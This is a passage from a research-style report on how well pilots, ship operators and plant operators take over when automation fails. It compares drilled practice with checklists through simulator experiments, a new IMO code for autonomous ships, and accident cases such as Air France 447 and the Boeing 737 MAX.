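In a second experiment, 25 trainees flew a less familiar twin-engine simulator, with an engine failure as the urgent event. Urgency accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in error, compared with about 18 per cent in the single-engine experiment (both figures are calculated from the published statistics). The twin-engine experiment also included flights with no failure. Peng and colleagues concluded that familiarity reduces the harm done by urgent events.

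Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but the two experiments used different trainees, aircraft and emergencies. An engine failure in a twin-engine aircraft may be harder to handle than a stall in a Cessna. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would need to give the same failure on the same aircraft to trainees with different amounts of practice on it.

### What separates a useful drill from a routine one

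The evidence is strongest for varied practice, which led to far more successful landings without extra exercises or simulator time. Variation helps because it lets pilots learn which features of a failure matter and which are specific to one exercise. This fits the prediction that repeatedly drilling one failure ties pilots' responses to the signals used in training. The benefit was limited to the kind of problem pilots had practised and did not extend to a false airspeed reading, so an airline would still need to decide which kinds of failure to cover.

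Pilots also need to practise recognising problems separately. Those who worked out autopilot failures with hints became better at diagnosis, and those who watched a stall develop seemed to get better at recognising one. This practice doesn't have to make a session longer, since all three groups in the autopilot experiment trained for two hours. But instructors have to prepare more scenarios and know when to give a hint.

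The effect of surprise is harder to isolate. Training in the 2018 experiment combined it with variation, and training in the stall experiment deliberately excluded it. The case for including surprise rests mostly on Casner's finding that pilots did worse when familiar emergencies came unexpectedly. Surprise also wears off quickly, because after one unannounced failure in a session, pilots expect another. Some trainers teach crews to begin with fixed steps and leave analysis until the aircraft is stable. For example, an exercise described by the Flight Safety Foundation uses callouts for pitch, power and wings.

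None of these experiments tested how far apart practice sessions should be. The best evidence on that is still the naval simulation, whose results favoured spreading the training out. Pilots in the varied group alternated between types of failure, but within about half an hour of flying, so their results are little help in deciding how to spread practice over a year.

A predictable drill has much the same weakness as a checklist, because both work best when the operator already knows which failure has occurred. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that advanced aircraft can get into too many states for "if-then" checklists to cover them all, and that pilots need to be able to adapt. Repeating a short list of announced failures cannot cover them all either. If an airline wants to replace some practice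 with checklists, it is probably safest to replace announced rehearsals of slow procedures that the checklist already sets out step by step. Practice in recognizing and diagnosing failures, and in flying by hand, is much harder to replace. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared a drill with a checklist, and the 2018 experiment did not include checklists.

### From the simulator to a real aircraft

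All these results may measure only how well simulator training prepares people for more time in a simulator. Landman and colleagues acknowledged this limitation by calling their test a "quasi-transfer" test, since pilots trained and were tested in the same simulator. A pilot might learn its quirks, or take risks there that they would never take with passengers on board.

Both groups in the 2018 experiment trained for about half an hour in the same simulator, so familiarity with it cannot explain why one landed safely so much more often. The advantage could still be larger or smaller in a real aircraft, where a mistake can kill people and the surprise is probably greater.

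The evidence against relying on predictable drills also depends less on the simulator's realism than the evidence for varied drills does. If pilots struggle in a simulator of their own aircraft when a familiar emergency takes a new form, there is little reason to expect them to do better in flight.

In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, 11 of 13 pilots said that training had helped them recognise in real flight when they had lost their sense of the aircraft's position or motion. This offers some support for training, but the pilots could not know how they would have coped without it, and people who have had useful training may be more inclined to credit it.

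Researchers can make simulator tests more realistic by waiting longer between training and testing. In the experiments on varied practice, autopilot failures and stall recovery, pilots took the test in the same session as the training or soon afterwards. Real failures may come months later, when some of the advantage of better training could have faded.

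## Experiments and training rules for ships under remote supervision

Some shipping companies are now moving the job of taking over from automation ashore, where an operator in a remote operations centre watches ships on screens and steps in when a ship's own system cannot cope. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot is already aboard and has only one aircraft to fly, but a remote operator may have to supervise several ships at once, as Man and Persson note in their work on centres for electric vehicle ferries. Massterly, a Norwegian company, has supervised three ships simultaneously from its centre in a trial, according to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*.

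The handicap Bainbridge described is more severe for a remote operator, who may have been looking at another ship when one runs into trouble, and who cannot feel the ship roll or look out of the bridge window. In one respect, though, checklists suit this job better than flying. The operator sits at a desk, where the centre can show a procedure on a screen next to the ship's data, while a pilot may have to look down at a tablet strapped to one leg.

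### Twenty seconds or a minute to act

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested five factors that might affect a remote operator. Each of the 32 participants had to intervene twice in a simulation, first in a handover and then in an unprompted takeover. The table shows the effect of each factor on overall performance.

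| Factor | Conditions compared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators or gamers | Neither group did better than the other |
| Passive watching | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, but performance only slightly |
| Ships supervised | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 |
| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse without it |

The decision support system is the closest thing in this experiment to an on-screen checklist, and people did better with it. That is encouraging for written aids, but such a system can also recommend a manoeuvre directly, which takes less reading than a list of steps. The overall effect combines the 20-second and 60-second windows, so the system may have helped in only one of them. Veitch and colleagues also did not vary how much people had practised, so the result cannot show whether the system would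 make up for missed training.

The small effect of watching time offers limited reassurance. Half an hour is much shorter than a normal watch at sea, and the result does not cover operators who have not handled a ship for months. It is consistent with the air traffic control experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, in which the delay depended on how much work the automation had left people to do. An operator may already be poorly prepared to take over after watching for only five minutes.

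Handovers always came first, which makes them hard to compare with takeovers. By the second event, participants had already intervened once and had good reason to expect more trouble, so an unprompted takeover would look easier than it would be on an ordinary day.

The experiment also had few participants for its number of factors. Five factors with two conditions each give 32 combinations, and there were 32 participants. If each person had a different combination, the comparison for each factor was between 16 people and 16 others. Groups of that size give a good chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, but can easily miss a smaller one.

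This matters most for the result about gamers, because a shipping company might use it to justify hiring gamers and skipping the nautical training. A small experiment that finds no difference between two groups doesn't show that they are equally good. The gamers and navigators may also have done equally well for different reasons. Gamers are used to controlling things quickly through a screen, while navigators know how ships move and how other ships are likely to behave. Veitch and colleagues concluded that both groups had skills that transferred to the task.

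The experiment compared gamers with navigators, not people who had drilled the task with people who had not. Neither playing games nor navigating a ship from its bridge is practice at taking over a ship from shore, and both groups might improve a great deal with such practice. Two short interventions also leave out most of what a professional may have to deal with, such as a fire or an engine failure. The result gives reason to question whether years at sea are enough preparation for this job, but it does not show that professional training is unnecessary.

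### Deciding whether to take over

An operator also has to decide whether to take over, since intervening when the automation is right can create a new danger. Other researchers tested this decision with seven deck officers in a full-scale bridge simulator. Each officer supervised an 80-metre container ship in the same eight traffic situations, in random order, which gave 56 runs across the seven officers. The situations came from records of ferry crossings of Storfjorden, a fjord in north-western Norway.

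When the ship was about to enter a difficult situation, the navigation system alerted the officer, who came onto the bridge. A chart showed the original route and the system's planned manoeuvre, which would begin one to two minutes after the alert. The officer needed to take over if the plan was dangerous or poor, and to let the system proceed if it was sound. The researchers had scripted the plans and asked independent experts which ones required intervention.

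The published totals imply that officers should have intervened in half of the runs. One officer intervened in seven of the eight situations, catching every bad plan but also overruling three of the four good ones. Another intervened only twice, so must have missed at least two bad plans.

Performance also depended heavily on the traffic. In one situation, all seven officers correctly took over. In another, five of the seven took over when the experts thought they should not have. The second situation was confusing because a ferry gave way to a large cruise ship even though the collision regulations gave the ferry priority, so a reasonable officer might have disagreed with the experts.

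The alert ensured that the officers noticed the problem, and they had at least a minute to respond, but they had difficulty diagnosing the situation. When one ship is crossing from the right, an officer who sees a planned turn to starboard can infer that the system has detected the other ship and applied the rule to give way. In heavier traffic, the same planned turn may have several explanations, and officers tended to take over when they could not see the reason for a manoeuvre.

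After the runs, the officers rated how well they had understood the system's reasoning. These ratings had no clear connection with how often they made the right decision. Seven people are too few to rule out a connection, but companies should be cautious about relying on operators' own ratings of how well they understand the automation.

A checklist could remind an officer to work out which ships must give way and whether the planned route passes clear of each of them, but the officer would still have to make those judgements, and checking every ship might use up the minute. Practice on varied traffic seems a more natural way to improve those judgements, especially if the automation's plans are wrong in some exercises and right in others. If every exercise contained a bad plan, officers would learn to intervene every time. The experiment tested neither method, because all seven officers supervised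 the ship without a checklist or special training for the comparison.

### How long a captain needs

The researchers chose the short windows in both experiments. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners, who are qualified to command merchant ships, to find out how long a takeover takes on real ships. A captain is often off the bridge while a junior officer is in charge, so from the captain's point of view the ship is running by itself. When the officer calls for help, the captain has to reach the bridge, work out what is happening and take control.

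The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to get there and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. For routine calls, they estimated 6.1 minutes. The longest estimate for an emergency was 10 minutes. More experienced captains did not report being any faster (the correlation was almost exactly zero).

The researchers also asked captains about particular emergencies. In their most stressful ones, captains recalled needing about 3.1 minutes to respond and having 8.1 minutes before it would have been too late. In their most recent ones, they recalled needing 3.2 minutes and having 10.3. They responded about equally fast, probably because they could not tell how urgent a call was until they reached the bridge.

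These figures are rough because they rely on captains' memories, the sample was small, and captains whose ships came to harm may have been less likely to take part. Wróbel and colleagues also note that the captains had to walk to the bridge, whereas a remote operator would normally be sitting near the controls. The estimates may therefore be too long for a remote centre, although an operator who is busy with another ship will also lose some time.

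The table applies the time condition to these windows, using the same illustrative figures as before: 10 seconds to notice, 15 seconds to find the list and 5 seconds for each step. For the captains, the 3.1 minutes replace the 10 seconds to notice. The figures include no time for stabilising the ship.

| Situation | Time window | Steps that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Veitch, shorter window | 20 seconds | None |
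| Veitch, longer window | 60 seconds | 7 |
| Supervised ship in Storfjorden | 1 to 2 minutes | 7 to 19 |
| Captains' most stressful emergencies | 8.1 minutes | 57 |

A list that opened automatically would leave time for only two steps in the 20-second window, too few for most procedures. The captains' emergencies left time to read almost any list. Whether a checklist can work therefore depends more on the type of emergency than on whether it happens at sea. A company could sort its emergencies by the time available before deciding which ones to drill. It should use the shortest plausible window for each, because an average of eight minutes includes cases with much less time.

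The survey also suggests that remote operators will have more trouble with diagnosis than captains do, because an operator who takes over a ship with nobody on board has no officer to ask. In the most stressful emergencies, 27 of 37 captains said the handover from the officer on the bridge had been effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms and messages.

Designers of a remote support centre in Stockholm had to decide what remote operators need to see. The centre supports passenger boats in the archipelago that still have crews, so its work is less demanding than supervising an empty ship. Each vessel can transmit thousands of technical signals. To choose which ones to send, the designers worked with three shipping companies between 2021 and 2024, recreating situations from the crews' own stories in workshops and realistic simulations. They developed seven scenarios and connected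 three vessels to the centre. The trials were used to design the centre and did not measure how well its staff would take over. But scenarios built from crews' experience could also be used as drills, and could help designers decide what information a checklist should tell operators to look for.

### Acting first and reading afterwards

In *Bridge Resource Managements roll i hanterandet av en krissituation*, Berggren and Stenman (2022), two students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, watched what ships' officers do with a checklist when something fails on the bridge. They put three pairs of working seafarers and two pairs of final-year students in a simulator of a 220-metre cargo ship leaving Sydney. This undergraduate project is weak evidence about seafarers in general because it had only ten participants, most of whom Berggren and Stenman knew, but it recorded behaviour that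 the larger studies did not.

Both runs involved a faulty gyrocompass, which supplies the ship's heading to the autopilot, the radars and the electronic chart. In the first run, one of the gyrocompasses suddenly showed a heading 30 degrees off during a turn, and an alarm sounded. The pairs had only a checklist for starting up the bridge. In the second run, the gyrocompass froze while the ship was on a steady course, so the heading on the display still looked right. This time the pairs had a full set of electronic emergency checklists, including one for this failure.

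The pairs took between 3 minutes 43 seconds and 8 minutes 9 seconds to notice the frozen compass. They took about 6 minutes 20 seconds on average, long enough for a ship at their starting speed of 13 knots to travel about two and a half kilometres. The right checklist was available throughout, but nobody had a reason to open it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty missed a navigation fault for much longer, as the next section describes.

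The most experienced pair noticed first and one student pair noticed last, but the other student pair was slightly faster than one of the professional pairs. With only five pairs, this order could easily be due to chance.

Once they had noticed the fault, all five pairs acted from memory and opened the checklist afterwards to see whether they had forgotten anything. None worked through it in order, so they used a do list as a verification list. Airline pilots do something similar with memory items, but airlines choose those steps in advance and train pilots to perform them, whereas the seafarers improvised. None of them performed the checklist's initial actions correctly, although they had received the list beforehand and had time to memorise them.

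The checklist still seems to have helped. One pair said it prompted them to consider slowing down, which they had not done in the first run. Everyone rated its usefulness 5 or higher on an eight-point scale. Among the professionals, the most experienced pair gave the lowest ratings and completed only about half of the list. Both members of the pair with seven years' experience rated it 7, and they completed all of it. This is consistent with a list mainly supplying steps that people have not learned or cannot recall.

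These ratings deserve some caution. The students' external supervisor worked for Maranics, which made the electronic checklists, and the participants knew the students. Participants also had the emergency checklists only in the second run, after they had all dealt with one compass failure. Any improvement could be due to that practice instead of the checklists, as with the new displays in the NASA experiment.

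Berggren and Stenman considered giving half of the pairs the emergency checklists in the first run. They decided against it because the checklists contained the solution, which those pairs would then have known in the second run. Keeping the pairs in separate groups throughout would have avoided this problem.

None of these maritime studies directly compared a checklist with drilled practice. Veitch and colleagues tested an aid but did not vary practice, the Storfjorden study tested neither, and the Chalmers student study gave every participant some of both. The best evidence on replacing a refresher with an aid still comes from the simulated waste-water plant.

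### What the international code expects of operators

Regulators have had to write rules without that comparison. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111*. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). It is voluntary for now. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would come into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*.

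Under the code, published in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), remote operators should be qualified to at least the level that the international convention on seafarers' training requires. They should also be trained in remote operations and demonstrate that they can do the job. When a company assigns them to a ship, they should become familiar with its equipment and with its routine and emergency procedures. Gamers would therefore have to qualify before they could be hired as remote operators under the code, regardless of their results in the experiment.

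The code also calls for a ship's required drills to extend, as appropriate, to the remote centre and its operators. Any crew on board should train with the remote operators for emergencies and system failures. However, the training chapter does not specify the number of simulator hours, the interval between refreshers, or whether operators should know in advance what will fail. A company could therefore follow the code with the kind of predictable drill that prepared pilots badly for unfamiliar failures.

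Under the code, companies should prepare written contingency plans for all expected emergencies, and operators should follow those plans but adjust them as needed. Operators can adjust a plan sensibly only if they understand the ship and the emergency. The code has no provision allowing a company to hold fewer drills because it has good plans.

Under the code, operators should always be able and prepared to take over, and should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation first. The code does not define ample time in seconds or minutes, or limit how many ships one person may supervise, although adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval. The results with three ships suggest that this review should include a test of how well operators can still take over.

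The code's most useful provision for short takeover windows may be the fallback state, which the ship enters automatically when it can no longer operate within its approved limits. The ship should then notify the operator and avoid causing harm until normal operation resumes. A well-designed fallback state could extend a 20-second window to several minutes, giving the operator time to use a checklist. It is also similar to the automatic response Bainbridge recommended for failures that develop within seconds. But it works only if the ship detects that something is wrong. The ship may carry on as normal if its compass freezes undetected, or if its software assigns high confidence to a bad manoeuvre.

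Seafarers normally have to show recent service at sea to renew their certificates, but the code also lets national authorities accept experience in a remote centre instead. This makes sense for operators who regularly steer ships from the centre, but those who mostly watch could keep renewing their certificates while losing the skill that the certificates are meant to guarantee. Routine operation did not preserve the start-up skill at the simulated plant, and there is little reason to expect watching to do better for ship handling. Authorities could avoid this loss of skill by also requiring a takeover exercise in a simulator at each renewal.

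IMO plans to restart a working group in December 2026 to organise an experience-building phase, and will use the results to write the mandatory code. During this phase, companies could record how long real takeovers last and how much time was left. Those that already run simulator exercises could also vary the interval between refreshers and test operators with and without a checklist. Regulators could then use the data to set the training hours and refresher intervals that the present code leaves out.

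## Accident reports and operators' own accounts

Accident investigators study takeovers in which the danger was real, whereas participants in simulator experiments know their mistakes can't hurt them. The investigators usually have recordings that show what the crew did second by second. Their reports can establish whether a procedure existed for the failure, whether the crew found and began it, whether they had practised that failure, and how much time they had.

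### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then most likely blocked the pitot probes, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The French investigation authority, the BEA, describes the accident in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

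The existing procedure had two parts. The first was an emergency manoeuvre that crews had to perform from memory if the false speed put the flight in danger. The second was the written procedure with the pitch and thrust table, for use once the aircraft was stable. Airbus had published these as a single procedure, which Air France had divided. A crew who saw no immediate danger would skip the first part, and the second contained no reminder to turn off the automatic systems.

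Neither copilot called for either part, although within 11 seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, one of them said that they had lost the speeds. The other was already raising the nose, and the aircraft climbed and slowed down. His colleague read out fault messages in no clear order and told him several times to descend. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection, and the pilot at the controls kept pulling back. When the captain returned, about 50 seconds after the warning began, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

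Both copilots had practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure in a simulator, one about six months earlier and the other about four. BEA thought they failed to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure because the real failure looked different from the exercise. The exercise had no fault messages, whereas in flight they came one after another and none indicated unreliable airspeed. Pilots had also trained for the emergency manoeuvre at low altitude, which may have taught them to associate it with avoiding the ground. BEA (2012) listed the lack of high-altitude training in manual flying and in the unreliable-airspeed procedure among the factors behind the accident.

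More practice of the same exercise might not have been enough. BEA wanted crews to rehearse the call for the procedure until it became automatic, but it also concluded that airspeed failures take too many forms for airlines to train pilots in all of them. The crew also had little time to read, with only 46 seconds before the lasting stall warning. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, a crew could have completed four written steps in that time only by spending none of it on stabilising the aircraft.

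### The Boeing 737 MAX

The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a memory item, a procedure pilots perform without first consulting a checklist. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted activation as runaway trim, a known failure, and cut off the electric trim motor within seconds.

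MCAS moved the trim in bursts, stopped when the pilot trimmed the other way, and started again a few seconds later. This didn't look much like the runaway trim that pilots had learned about, in which the trim usually keeps moving. At the same time, a false stall warning shook the control column, and messages showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air crew looked for the airspeed checklist and countered the trim more than 20 times, but never used the cut-off switches. They crashed about 11 minutes after take-off.

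A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. They had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, used the cut-off switches and completed the flight. Nobody had told them about MCAS, so a crew could use the memory item successfully without that knowledge, but it was much less certain that a crew would think to use it.

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA described the failure to pilots and told them to use the runaway-trim procedure. The Ethiopian crew used the cut-off switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the trim by hand, which they needed to do next. The electric trim came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off. The crew had the right procedure and began it, but had never rehearsed it against this failure in a simulator. Before the MAX returned to service,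 the FAA required pilots to have simulator training that included MCAS.

### US Airways 1549

A crew can also choose the best available checklist and still run out of time. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the captain turned on the engine ignition and started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity. He then took control and told the first officer to get out the checklist for a loss of thrust in both engines. The aircraft never climbed above about 3,060 feet.

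The checklist had three parts and suited a failure at cruising altitude, where a crew has time to restart an engine. The first officer began part one. Both pilots realised they were flying too slowly for the best chance of a restart and were too low to gain the speed by diving. They landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after hitting the birds, without reaching the later parts of the checklist, which covered ditching. All 155 people got out, five with serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

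The FAA (2025) reproduces the investigation's findings that the checklist did not fully apply but was the most applicable one in the handbook, and that the pilots would have been more likely to finish one written for low altitude. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers write such a checklist. In its *Aircraft Accident Report*, it also asked for guidelines on the length of emergency checklists, the time they take, the order of critical steps, and ways for crews to leave the wrong checklist. Its example of a critical step was starting the auxiliary power unit. The captain had done that before anyone opened the handbook, so his knowledge made up for the order of the checklist's steps.

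Like the checklist, the airline's training covered this failure only at high altitude, and the NTSB recommended adding a low-altitude version to both initial and recurrent training. The crew's success therefore does not show that drilling the failure works. The NTSB attributed everyone's survival to the crew's decisions and teamwork, but also to the nearby rescuers and to equipment for long flights over water, which the aircraft happened to be carrying although the route did not require it.

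### Royal Majesty

The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had far more time, but did not know anything was wrong. In June 1995, about an hour after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. The receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its heading and speed, without correcting for drift from wind and current. It gave a brief chirp and showed the change in small letters on its display. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions as if they came from satellites.

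About 34 hours later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, some 17 miles off course. None of the more than 1,500 people on board were hurt. As with the frozen compass in the Chalmers simulator, nobody had a reason to open an emergency checklist.

A checklist that people use on a schedule can help them notice a silent failure. The ship's officers plotted its position every hour, but took it from the faulty satellite receiver. A second receiver, which used radio signals from land, showed the position correctly. An hourly checklist step to compare the two receivers would have exposed the error even if no one suspected it.

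A checklist would still depend on the person doing the check. One officer expected a buoy to be there, so he reported passing it although he had not seen it. The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on the automation, poor training in its use, and faults in the design of the bridge system and its operating procedures.

### Three Mile Island and symptom-based procedures

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut down automatically after its main feedwater pumps stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out, which showed only that the valve had lost the electrical signal holding it open, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

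The operators had procedures for a loss of cooling water, but first had to recognise that they were losing it. A gauge showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system, which suggested that the reactor was gaining water when it was actually losing it. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill up, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About 2 hours and 20 minutes passed before someone closed a second valve and stopped the leak, and roughly half of the reactor core melted.

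The operators had time to read almost any procedure, so a faster one would have made little difference. Practice had not prepared them for this failure, because their simulator could not reproduce it. The rule about the pressuriser was right in other circumstances but made things worse in this one. Adding power had the same effect for some pilots in the Delft experiment.

Afterwards, American nuclear plants rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms. The older, event-based procedures each covered one type of event, such as a broken pipe or a leaking steam generator, so operators had to diagnose the event before they could choose a procedure. With symptom-based procedures, operators check in a fixed order whether the nuclear reaction has stopped, the core is covered and cooled, heat is leaving the system and the containment building is intact. If one of these conditions is not met,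 the procedure gives steps to restore it, whatever the cause.

A symptom-based procedure turns part of a contingent task into a fixed series of checks, so operators can protect the plant before they know what has failed. Setting a known pitch and power after losing airspeed readings works in a similar way. But the procedure has to use the right symptoms. One that relied on the pressuriser level alone would have led the operators at Three Mile Island to the same mistake. The plants also improved their instruments, simulators and operator training after the accident, so their later safety record cannot show how much the new procedures contributed.

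### The cases compared

The table gives the answers for each case, with the two MAX crashes listed separately.

| Case | Did a procedure exist? | Did the crew find and begin it? | Had they practised the failure? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Yes | No | Yes, but at low altitude and without fault messages | 46 seconds to the lasting stall warning, 4 min 23 s to impact |
| Lion Air 610 | Yes, for runaway trim | No | Not in this form | About 11 minutes from take-off |
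| Ethiopian 302 | Yes, with a bulletin about MCAS | Yes, but could not regain control | Not in this form | About 6 minutes from take-off |
| US Airways 1549 | Only for high altitude | Yes, but could not finish | Only at high altitude | About 3.5 minutes |
| Royal Majesty | None that the fault would prompt | No | No | About 34 hours |
| Three Mile Island | Yes, once operators knew the cause | Not in time | No | About 2 h 20 min to closing the valve |

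Time alone does not explain the outcomes. The people with the most time did not begin a suitable procedure soon enough, while the US Airways crew began theirs almost at once. In four of the six cases, the main difficulty was noticing the failure or working out which procedure applied, which fits the expectation that emergency checklists help least with those steps. None of the crews, including the one that saved everyone on board, had practised the failure in the form it took.

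### The crews who landed

Six famous cases are a poor sample of takeovers because investigators write long reports about crashes and very few about flights that land normally after a failure. The table would look the same even if most successful crews had also ignored the checklist or never practised the failure.

The Air France 447 investigation is unusual because BEA also compared reports and statements from crews in 17 other events in similar conditions. Those crews rarely called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure either. Some found it hard to choose a procedure among so many warnings. Others were sure their airspeed readings were wrong, so they thought a procedure for "unreliable" airspeed did not apply. Many crews noticed the stall warning but tended to disbelieve it.

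Like the copilots of Air France 447, crews in similar incidents largely went without the checklist, but they survived, so that omission alone is unlikely to explain the crash. Some of them said they had set pitch and thrust before doing anything else. The Air France flight differed in that the pilot kept raising the nose and no one stopped him. The comparison favours practice in basic hand flying over more practice in finding the procedure, although it relies partly on the surviving crews' own statements, and their aircraft may have met less severe icing or turbulence.

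Hindsight creates a second problem. A reader who knows that the probes had iced up can see at once which page the crew needed, but the crew were faced with an autopilot disconnection, a rolling aircraft and a series of messages about other systems. Simulator trials give a better idea of how obvious the right page is. *Startle Update* (Rosenkrans, 2015) describes one in which a bird strike stopped one engine of a simulated Boeing 747 and made two others surge. The crews were qualified airline pilots and all of them landed, but 67 per cent carried out the procedure for several engines flaming out or stalling, although their training called for the surge procedure.

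An accident also usually has several plausible causes. The Air France copilots lacked high-altitude practice, had a procedure whose title and conditions confused other crews, and got no message that their airspeed readings were unreliable. Correcting any one of these problems might have changed the outcome, but a single flight cannot show which. The two Lion Air crews offer a better comparison because they faced the same fault in the same aircraft, but the pilots were different, and one crew had an extra person to help them think.

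### Failures of design

A more basic objection is that several of these emergencies should never have reached the crew. On this view, comparing checklists with drills takes a faulty design for granted. The clearest example is the MAX, where Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event. This removed the need for a takeover, which neither a better memory item nor more training could have done.

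The Air France cockpit also made diagnosis harder. The aircraft's computers had detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent, but the cockpit did not clearly display this, according to BEA. The stall warning stopped when the measured speeds became too low for the computers to accept as valid. When the pilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. Each pilot also had a separate sidestick, so neither could easily see what the other was doing. At Three Mile Island, a light showing the valve's actual position would have prevented the most damaging mistake, and Royal Majesty's autopilot could have sounded an alarm when it lost its satellite position.

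The history of airspeed failures supports this objection. As BEA recounts, a Boeing 727 crashed in 1974 after its pitot probes iced over, and the NTSB recommended that pilots learn to fly by pitch when their speed displays fail. The Boeing 757 described earlier crashed in February 1996, and eight months later another 757 crashed off Peru because someone had left tape over its pressure sensors after maintenance. Many crews, at that airline and others, had not received the information they should have after the first 757 crash. Thirty-five years after the 727 crash, pilots still depended on their airlines to teach them to fly by pitch.

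Redesign has limits too. According to the findings on US Airways 1549 that the FAA reproduces, neither screens nor other design changes to keep birds out are viable for engines like the ones on that flight. A warning that the engines were beyond restarting could have helped the crew, but the NTSB noted that no engine on the market could identify what kind of damage it had suffered. The pilots therefore spent part of their three and a half minutes trying to restart engines that could not recover.

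Design and preparation also overlap more than the objection suggests. An "unreliable airspeed" message would have been a design change, but it would have worked by leading the crew to a checklist. An airline cannot redesign its aircraft, so it has to prepare its crews for the ones it flies. But if crews can survive a failure only by diagnosing it within seconds, the airline can report it to the manufacturer as a fault instead of giving pilots one more item to memorise.

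### What pilots say they rely on

Investigators rarely examine successful takeovers, so researchers have asked pilots about them. Cruit, Kochan and colleagues (2022), in *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures*, interviewed 50 US airline pilots for about an hour each. The pilots had been flying for 25 years on average. They described the most surprising events of their careers, how they had responded, and what guidance they had lacked.

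When asked about their two most surprising events, the pilots most often described failures of aircraft systems such as engines, hydraulics and landing gear. Weather and other hazards outside the aircraft came next, followed by problems with passengers, crew or cargo. Few described a failure of the automation or the navigation computers. The pilots therefore had mostly other events in mind, and some of their advice may not apply to takeovers from failing automation.

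Pilots said they relied on checklists, but seldom on checklists alone. They also followed the rule "aviate, navigate, communicate", which puts control of the aircraft first, and got help from colleagues in the cockpit and on the ground. Some described "winding the clock", which means deliberately taking time to think before acting. When no checklist existed, or the one they had was incomplete or wrong, they adapted a procedure they knew or worked from their understanding of the system. One pilot recognised that smoke came from an electrical fire because of previous experience with one.

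This suggests that experience fills the gaps in written procedures, as Bainbridge expected, but it does not show that simulator training provides that experience. When pilots described their most surprising events, they mentioned their general expertise more often than their training. Most had received some training for unexpected events, but a few said it had been limited or had contained no real surprise. They wanted more simulator sessions, especially with unexpected events.

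The pilots also rated themselves above 4 out of 5 on average for confidence and flexible thinking, and most said that pilots in general handle unexpected events well. The researchers recruited pilots through personal contacts and email, and those who had coped badly may have been less likely to volunteer. Cruit and colleagues did not measure performance, and they considered the results too weak to recommend any particular training, even for an experiment.

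### A startle routine in airline service

Pilots' accounts are more useful for showing whether people use a method they have learned. Simulator experiments have tested short routines for recovering from startle and surprise, and one major European airline has taught such a routine, called Reset, for several years. Pilots first protect themselves, for example by putting on oxygen masks, and bring the aircraft under control. They then announce a reset, press back into their seats, breathe in deeply and out slowly, tense and relax their muscles, and ask how their colleague is doing. After that, they call out everything they observe before drawing conclusions.

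Reset is a kind of checklist for the crew's state of mind, but the crew has to do it from memory when memory may be failing. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten of the airline's pilots, seven of them instructors, for *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*. All ten liked the method. One crew noticed a warning light only after using it, which suggests it can help with diagnosis as well as stress.

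Pilots rarely performed the whole routine. Most skipped the muscle exercise but kept the breathing and the question to their colleague. One pilot who asked the question learned that the other was badly startled and believed he had caused the problem himself. The question is the only step that does not depend on startled pilots recognising their own condition.

The main obstacle to using the routine was the urge to act. Pilots felt they were losing valuable time, or said afterwards that they had acted at once and forgotten to think. Vlaskamp and colleagues call this the startle paradox: as a pilot's stress increases, the routine becomes more useful but harder to start. Some pilots were also reluctant to admit they were startled, in what one called a "tough-guy culture". Others could not see where the routine would fit into an emergency descent, when the crew must put on masks, perform several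 memory items and lose altitude quickly.

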